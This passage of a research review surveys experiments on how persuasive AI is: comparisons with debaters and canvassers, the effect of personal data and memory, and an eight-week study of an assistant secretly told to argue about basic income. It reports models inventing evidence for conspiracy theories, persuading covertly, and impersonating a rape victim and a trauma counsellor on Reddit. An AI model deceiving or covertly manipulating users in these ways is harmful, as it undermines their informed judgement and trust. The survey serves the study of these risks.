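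Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, read the instructions it had followed, and saw how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but were only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. They trailed the AI systems in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

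The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may tell us little about real giving. The objection is fair, because persuading someone to give away part of a bonus she has just received is much easier than persuading her to set up a monthly payment.

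### Why the AI won

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each one. The AI systems averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. Over six replies, that comes to about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from the debater.

To test whether this explained the lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to the debaters' length and pace, with replies of about 55 words sent after about 92 seconds. The lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take less than two points. People talked with the slower AI for about as many turns as with the fast one, so the lead didn't disappear because they lost interest.

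AI's lead may come mainly from making more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI. Participants also thought the slowed AI had weaker arguments and taught them less. Their sense that it understood them fell too, but only by about half as much.

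This evidence doesn't quite isolate information as the cause. The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, and a reader who gets 294 words in an instant may have less chance to think of objections. The debaters also seem to have been more persuasive per claim. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that coached debaters made four or five per conversation, yet they did as well as an AI that made 12. The causes are also hard to separate in a smaller experiment described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025). The AI wrote four times as many sentences as human persuaders and offered practical help, such as the names of vegan brands, but it also agreed with people more often and made more pleasant conversation.

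The slowed AI, which had a person's limits, did no better than a well-prepared debater. AI therefore seems to persuade better than people by supplying more of what good debaters already supply. A campaign might get much of the same effect by putting a team of researchers and fast typists behind each canvasser, though this would be extremely expensive.

But the number of claims can affect whether persuasion is fair, because people need time to inspect the reasons they are given. Someone who meets 37 factual claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including time spent typing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion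 as accurate ones.

### Earlier results

A year earlier, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and found AI ahead of humans by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The results varied widely, though. Five of the twelve comparisons used older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven asked people to read one fixed text, which removes the AI's advantage in speed because a human author can spend hours writing it. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages, but they warned that twelve results are too few to separate these factors reliably.

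One of the seven studies had already found AI more persuasive than humans. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people paid to steer quiz takers towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the recommended answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with human persuaders. When the recommended answer was wrong, they chose it about 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with humans. Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people grew wary after seeing that Claude was unreliable. The researchers attributed Claude's success to the conviction in its language. That explanation doesn't fit the later experiments, in which the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans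 and were still more persuasive.

Lin and colleagues' experiments on voters, published in *Nature* in 2025, didn't include human persuaders. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where opinions were presumably less settled.

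David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift in the presidential race was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. This comparison is much less exact than one between persuaders on the same task, because the participants had agreed to a conversation and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Most people see political adverts while waiting for something else. The use of factual claims was again among the strongest predictors of success, though the claims were again not always accurate. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, although all of them had instructions to stick to the facts.

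### Persuading people of falsehoods

If AI persuades with facts, it might have an advantage when arguing for true claims, because there is more good evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The study had no human persuaders. Costello and colleagues also left out control conversations, because people in similar earlier experiments had hardly changed their beliefs after chatting about an unrelated topic.

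The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had much the same effect in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of invented evidence. It dropped to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

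Such corrections more than reversed the average effect, which is encouraging, but they came immediately after the deception. Most people who are misled in ordinary life don't get a point-by-point correction so soon. Participants also rated the model that misled them as more collaborative than the model that debunked conspiracies, and its arguments as stronger.

Debunking did have some advantages over promotion. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. In the last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts, and debunking changed what they were willing to share much more than promotion did. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

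Debunking gained a much larger advantage over promotion when Costello and colleagues, in their third experiment, told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third as much as before, while debunking remained about as effective. In roughly one promotional conversation in seven, the model failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the others, it still persuaded some people by arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion, which fact-checkers would miss if they examined one claim at a time.

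Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by between 16 and 23 points, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A campaign manager who wants 200 canvassers to lie has to find 200 people willing to do it, and any of them might talk to a journalist. An operator with a compliant model avoids this safeguard. Training models to refuse would restore part of it, but that depends on their developers.

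### Arguing back

AI may also persuade people more easily because they argue with it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant thought, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also used "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own view. People who argue back tend to convince themselves, because each rebuttal makes them find another reason for what they already think.

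People apparently saw little point in arguing with something they couldn't persuade. In pilot studies, many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when Tomaino told them that it could be persuaded or when they had the explicit goal of changing its mind. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

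This effect depends on what people believe about AI, and those beliefs can change. Unlike the effect of long, rapid replies, it doesn't depend on how much the AI writes. A woman who opposes a basic income might dispute a canvasser's argument for it but let the same argument pass when her assistant writes it. The effect probably explains little of the AI's lead over the debaters, because those participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI, though some may have guessed.

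Other evidence on this point is mixed. Reason magazine reported that in the experiment behind *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. However, they were guessing, and a persuasive argument may have made them suspect a machine. Researchers who described their own ChatGPT experiment in Tech Policy Press found little evidence that people were persuaded because the source was an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

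### Beyond a paid text conversation

All these contests took place in writing, which suits a language model better than a canvasser who normally works face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues also slowed the human persuaders down by disabling copying and pasting and by stopping them from typing while they waited for a reply. They did this to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, but a canvasser in a real text campaign could paste in a prepared answer. The restrictions could matter a good deal if speed explains most of the AI's lead.

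The participants were also volunteers who were paid about £12 an hour to take part. Outside an experiment, many people would never start such a conversation, and those who did could leave at any time. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, which weakens his argument somewhat, but it is still a reasonable challenge to treating a 13-point shift in an experiment as a forecast of what AI will do outside one.

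Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. But he describes one case outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post from anonymous accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. It seems to have outperformed about 98% of human users. It didn't rely on facts alone, since it also posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor.

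Most of the experiments measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants, five to ten months after they had taken part. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

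The persuaders and their audiences were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. In the year-long case, the experiments compare the assistant with the canvasser, but they don't show how it would do against a friend who has known the woman for years.

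## What an AI gains from knowing the user

In the year-long case, the friend knows the woman well and the canvasser hardly knows her. By December, the assistant also has a great deal of information about her. People who think AI influence is special often mean that the system learns what persuades each user and tailors its arguments to her. If they are right, an AI should be clearly more persuasive with personal information about the user than without it, and researchers can test that.

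### What a system can know and how it could use it

The woman's assistant knows what she tells it, such as her salary, and what it has saved from earlier conversations. It may also have access to records from elsewhere. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a feature OpenAI added to ChatGPT in June 2026 that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

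An AI system can also infer things the user never said. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* mentions signals the system could learn from, such as how engaged the user is and how she edits its drafts. Such inference is older than chatbots. In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that computers judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes more accurately than other people did.

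An AI could use this knowledge to choose its arguments, presenting a basic income as security to a user who fears for her job and as free time to one who is tired of hers. It could copy a user's tone, or wait to make its case until the evening after she has had a bad meeting. It could ask after her sick parent so often that she comes to think of it as a friend and stops checking what it tells her. Training might teach a model to single out the users who are easiest to sway. Researchers have tested tailored arguments, tone and closeness, but none of the experiments below tested whether an AI gains from choosing when to make its case.

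### Personal data beside other methods

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its persuasive strategy and whether it had personal information about the participant.

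The researchers used personal information in several ways. In the first experiment, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In later experiments, the researchers also used nine facts about each participant, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, to train models and to select their replies. Personal information added 0.43 points on average across all these methods, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal information accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

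Other changes to the persuader usually mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.4 points |
| Using ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply, with open Llama models | 2.3 points |
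| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |

The second model in the table is a reward model, which the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. But with commercial models, the gain was hardly larger than the gain from personal information. It was also unclear whether larger models were more persuasive among those that AI companies had trained for conversation, because each company had trained its models differently.

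Two of the eight strategies the researchers tried required the model to pay attention to the participant. In one, they told the model to draw out the participant's views before arguing, and in the other, they told it to appeal to the participant's moral values. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The most persuasive methods also made the AI less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect rose to 15.9 points and the share of inaccurate claims rose to 30%, about twice the average. The false claims may not have caused the persuasion, since a large Llama model became less accurate but no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make things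 up. Participants still heard more false claims, and the AI didn't need personal information about the participants to make those claims.

This is good evidence that a short profile adds little to a political argument with a stranger. However, participants could still tell the models without a profile why they disagreed during the conversation. The experiments therefore measured only the value of knowing those reasons beforehand, not the full value of adapting to a person. An average gain of 0.43 points could also hide a large effect on a few people.

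### Why some studies found larger gains

Earlier work suggested that personal data had a larger effect. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 and later versions of ChatGPT write messages for particular personalities. They asked for one iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts tended to prefer the extraverted advert. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were statistically significant.

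Most of these results measure how persuasive people found a message, not whether it changed their minds. Most of the studies also compared messages written for opposite personalities, so the effect may come from poor matches putting people off rather than good matches winning them over. The last study avoided this problem by comparing personalised adverts with generic ones. People who first saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip, but a personalised advert for Nike trainers had no clear effect. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also relied on ratings. It used ten real political adverts from Facebook and found that people rated those matching their personality as more persuasive.

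Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, discuss another possible reason for the disagreement. They had found that political messages tailored to demographic facts were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Teeny and Matz objected that the messages were barely personalised and that facts such as age and sex reveal little about a person's psychology. Hackenburg and Margetts conceded that the messages were barely personalised, but replied that demographic facts shape political attitudes and are what campaigns actually have. This is a fair reply for campaigns, but a personal assistant could learn much more about its user's character than a campaign can.

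*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* measured how debates changed people's opinions, and seemed to show that a few facts about a person made GPT-4 much more persuasive. 900 Americans debated a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human without them in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

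The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with facts about the person it was debating than without them. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. They still estimate that the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase. With only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

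The format of the debates may also matter. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't win by supplying dozens of checkable claims, as AI systems did in later experiments. A persuader limited to a few sentences may gain more from picking the right argument for the person. This would help explain why the two sets of results differ, though neither team tested it.

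Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation disappeared when researchers added a proper comparison group. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an example from Lin and colleagues' research on political chatbots. Three experiments suggested that personalisation was the chatbots' most effective strategy. In a fourth, the researchers gave some participants answers that were not personalised and found no significant difference.

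### Facts that bear on the choice

Knowledge about the user may help more when it is relevant to the decision. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The evidence supported several reasonable rankings, and the AI argued for one that the researchers had chosen in advance. With some participants, the AI framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. With others, it matched its manner to their personality, did both or did neither.

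Of the participants who received tailored arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who didn't. Participants who received them also moved closer to the AI's recommendation. Matching participants' personality had no reliable effect on what they chose. Participants whose arguments were tailored noticed the personalisation and said it had influenced them more, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, likeable or correct. A company that monitored only users' ratings of its AI could miss the change in their decisions.

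In contrast, Yazan and colleagues found that an AI was less persuasive when it explained its points with analogies and terms from users' work, studies or hobbies. Their 407 participants read about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. The AI then argued against the experts. Like the personalized explanations, praise and emojis made it less persuasive. Combining both approaches restored its persuasiveness but did not raise it above that of an assistant that used neither. Even with this plain assistant, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

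The contrast makes sense because an investor's values can give her a reason to prefer one stock to another, whereas comparing a flood barrier to an oven teaches a cook nothing new about the barrier. In the year-long case, the woman's fear of losing her job is relevant to basic income in a way that her taste in music isn't. But an honest adviser also needs relevant knowledge, so a rise in persuasion doesn't by itself show that an assistant has exploited what it knows.

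### Five days of relationship advice

Memory could also change what people tell an assistant and whose advice they want. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey of their personality, hobbies and life events, and the control group's started afresh each day.

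Most of the changes happened in all three groups. As the days passed, people felt closer to the AI, found it more competent and useful, became more willing to take its advice, and told it more about themselves. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close they felt or how much they later regretted sharing. The researchers plausibly attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure, but every participant used an AI, so some of the changes could have come from spending five days thinking about relationships.

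After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the AI's suggestions, though the survey group later largely caught up. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know people too soon may feel intrusive. But on the first day the memory group's AI had nothing to remember, only instructions on how to personalise, so people's initial reluctance may have been a reaction to the AI's manner rather than to what it knew about them.

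By the end, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The difference between the survey and control groups was statistically clear for experts but borderline for friends. The researchers suspect that an AI working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, while one that recalls past conversations feels more like a person and so competes with real people, but the study didn't test this explanation.

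The rate at which the memory group revealed personal details also grew faster than the control group's, although the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. This result was exploratory, and the overall difference between the groups was small. It still matters, because an assistant that remembers more and is told more could build a detailed picture of someone who doesn't feel she has confided in it.

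### Feeling known without being known

An AI can seem to know a person when it doesn't. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least was formal and distant. Separately, they gave half the participants a chatbot that could draw on earlier chats.

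Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot had a memory, but memory changed little else. Memory moved their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points on a 100-point scale, while warmth moved it by 14.5. Warmth also made people sadder when conversations ended and slightly more reliant on the chatbot. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory of them, those with a warm chatbot thought it was far more personalised than those with a cold chatbot did.

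People became most attached to a moderately warm model, not the warmest one, and ordinary models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth. In the first conversation, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. Their sadness at parting kept growing, though, and after a month the warmth had not improved their emotional health.

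Four weeks with the warm chatbots also made participants agree about 5 points more that AI is actually conscious, though most still doubted it. A single conversation had no such effect. Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether people who are attached to a chatbot are easier to persuade about other subjects, such as basic income. Attachment could plausibly have this effect, but it needs to be tested separately, because praise and emojis made the flood-barrier assistant less persuasive.

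### Friends, salespeople and campaigns

Human persuaders have always used what they know about people. A salesman who learns that a couple are expecting a baby may show them a safer car, or he may frighten them into buying one they can't afford. Whether he wrongs them depends on how he uses the knowledge, and the same is true of an AI assistant. But the couple know that he earns a commission, and they can leave the showroom. The woman in the year-long case has no comparable reason to be wary when her assistant recalls that she is worried about money.

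Campaigns target voters by profile, but the benefit is uncertain. Microtargeting can help only if different people respond differently to the same message, and researchers dispute how often they do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* summarises an experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which both targeted and untargeted messages changed opinions on basic income, but only targeted ones clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy. Tailoring has a better record in public health. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailoring to the reader helped to change behaviour. Tailored messages therefore had some benefit before language models could write them.

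Campaigns have had to spend time and money profiling people and writing a version of their message for each group. An AI system can write one for every voter at almost no extra cost. That supports the claim that AI does more of the same wrong human persuaders already do, but it doesn't show that the system understands any one voter better than a good canvasser would.

The GPT-4 debates come closest to a direct comparison, because some human debaters received the same six facts as the AI. Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did, but neither GPT-4 nor the humans gained enough from it to rule out chance. The humans also had no extra time to work out how to use the facts, so the comparison favours GPT-4, which reads instantly.

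The assistant is harder to compare with the friend. He knows the woman's face and her family, and he was there for events that she never told the assistant about. She also knows his opinions and blind spots, so she can discount his advice about politics and trust his advice about holidays. An assistant may hold a more complete record of her worries than any friend does, but she has no equivalent record of what has shaped its answers. This imbalance makes the assistant's influence harder for her to judge, even if it doesn't make the assistant more persuasive.

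None of these experiments gave an AI anything like a year of memory. Kirk's chatbots had four weeks of short conversations, and the relationship advisers had five days. Akbulut and colleagues also told their models not to speculate about users, so their results don't measure the effect of inferred traits. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, participants who already used an AI could bring a document describing their preferences, but they did so before the researchers divided them into groups, so the results can't show what that knowledge added. A better test would recruit people who have used one assistant for years and have it make the same argument to all of them, with its memory switched on for half and off for the rest.

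## What happens over weeks of ordinary use

Studies of repeated use are usually short. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, followed five days of advice-seeking. Records of longer use exist, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that much of this data belongs to the companies that run the chatbots. Outsiders have to work with transcripts that users publish or donate. Three political scientists avoided this problem by building their own assistant and paying people to use it for about three months.

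### An assistant with a hidden cause

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and offered them an assistant with web search, voice input and most of the other features of commercial products. For the first four weeks, participants used it for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly.

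The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to slip in arguments against their view of basic income, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant and ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

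Velez and his colleagues chose basic income, a subject on which opinions should have been easy to influence. Few Americans have firm views on it, and everyday questions about jobs and money offer chances to mention it.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
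| Change in the share supporting $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support could not be distinguished from no change. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. Velez and colleagues compare its size to the effect of campaign advertisements on how people rate a candidate, so a company that secretly gave its assistant this instruction would have achieved about as much as campaigns already do with advertising.

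The comparison with the open conversation needs care because the researchers measured its effect minutes after it ended, while a participant's last covert conversation might have been weeks earlier. In Hackenburg's experiments with debaters and canvassers, most of a large initial shift had disappeared after five to ten months. Velez and his colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted.

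### From the average to the people reached

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story at the top of the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

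An average over the whole group therefore understates the effect on the people reached. Some mentions didn't argue for the side the researchers had assigned, so the researchers counted only participants who had at least one conversation that argued for it. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share of such participants by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, these 51 people in every hundred account for the whole average shift of 0.034 SD, and their own average shift is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD.

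That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't fully explain the difference. The covert messages were also weak, because a sentence or two about basic income in an answer about rent gives the reader little evidence, and the experiments with debaters suggest that AI persuades largely by supplying a lot of evidence. The arguments against basic income were weaker still, because the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt.

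Part of the gap may also be due to the effect fading over time. Some participants had a conversation within 24 hours of the final survey in which basic income could naturally have come up. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the full sample. The researchers defined this group afterwards, based on what its members had chosen to talk about, so the result is only suggestive.

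More exposure to persuasion didn't produce a detectably larger effect. The researchers replayed conversations from before the covert phase to predict how often each participant would give the assistant an opportunity to persuade them. The third with the most predicted opportunities went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. However, the covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 SD, so if every conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. The experiment was too imprecise to detect a difference that small, and we can't infer from it what 20 or 50 such conversations would do.

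A small trial on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction works better when people are already discussing the subject. During the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. For half of them, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, about five times the covert effect on basic income. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction.

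### What users noticed

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, a difference of about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the control group did. They sent about as many messages too, although the weekly payments gave them a reason to keep going.

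Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because pushing harder would persuade more people but also be easier to notice. The openly persuasive conversation increased perceived persuasion about twelve times as much. A real example of pushing too hard came in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about baseball and sinus treatments. The trade-off is less of an obstacle when users raise a subject such as social media themselves, because an answer about it doesn't look out of place.

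The experiment may overstate what covert persuasion would achieve in practice. Participants were paid to keep talking, the home page steered them towards economics, and basic income divides Americans less than most political issues do. Velez and his colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

It may also understate what a determined company could do. The instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive or give them slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might meet persuasive material. The woman in the year-long case has used her assistant for much longer and has had no such warning. Still, occasional remarks of this kind would be unlikely to explain her move from opposing a basic income to supporting it, and a few long conversations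 on the subject would explain it better.

### How rarely people discuss politics with an assistant

Political conversations are uncommon. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a week in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms and 0.04% concerned abortion, while everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%.

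In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, the research group Free Systems found a similar rate in Anthropic's data from April and May. Politics accounted for about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20%.

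These figures count conversations, not people. Someone who has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, would have two or three about elections (0.51%) and about 30 that touch on politics or social issues (5.75%). The true numbers must vary widely, since some users never mention politics and others talk about little else. Claude's users may also differ from those of other assistants.

Rare conversations about politics could still matter if they reach people who haven't made up their minds. Velez and his colleagues think they more likely reach people who have, because those who raise politics tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. But one reader commenting on *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* suggests that voters ask about things they are unsure of, and another uses chatbots to look up obscure local contests. The large effect on a Massachusetts ballot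 measure in Lin's earlier experiments fits the first reader's suggestion. A covert instruction about a county council race might therefore have more effect than one about the presidency, and fewer journalists would be checking the answers.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* seems to suggest the opposite. Five-minute conversations produced changes that were still there two weeks later. Yue Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot, and rated it again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without revealing its aim.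 For the other four, it discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven people rated the scenarios a third time 14 to 16 days later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this comparison included only 26 people. After neutral conversations, the averages hardly changed.

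The difficulty is how the chatbot chose its direction. It argued for a lower rating if the first one was above 5, a higher rating if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. So it pushed every other rating towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, someone who usually thinks the manager's favouritism deserves about a 7 might give it an 8 when she is in a bad mood. If asked again on another day, she will probably give a lower number.

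Averaging all the ratings from the neutral conversations doesn't remove the problem, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split these ratings by whether they began above or below 5. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved. This is reasonable evidence of a short-term effect, although the result for leniency only just passed the usual statistical threshold.

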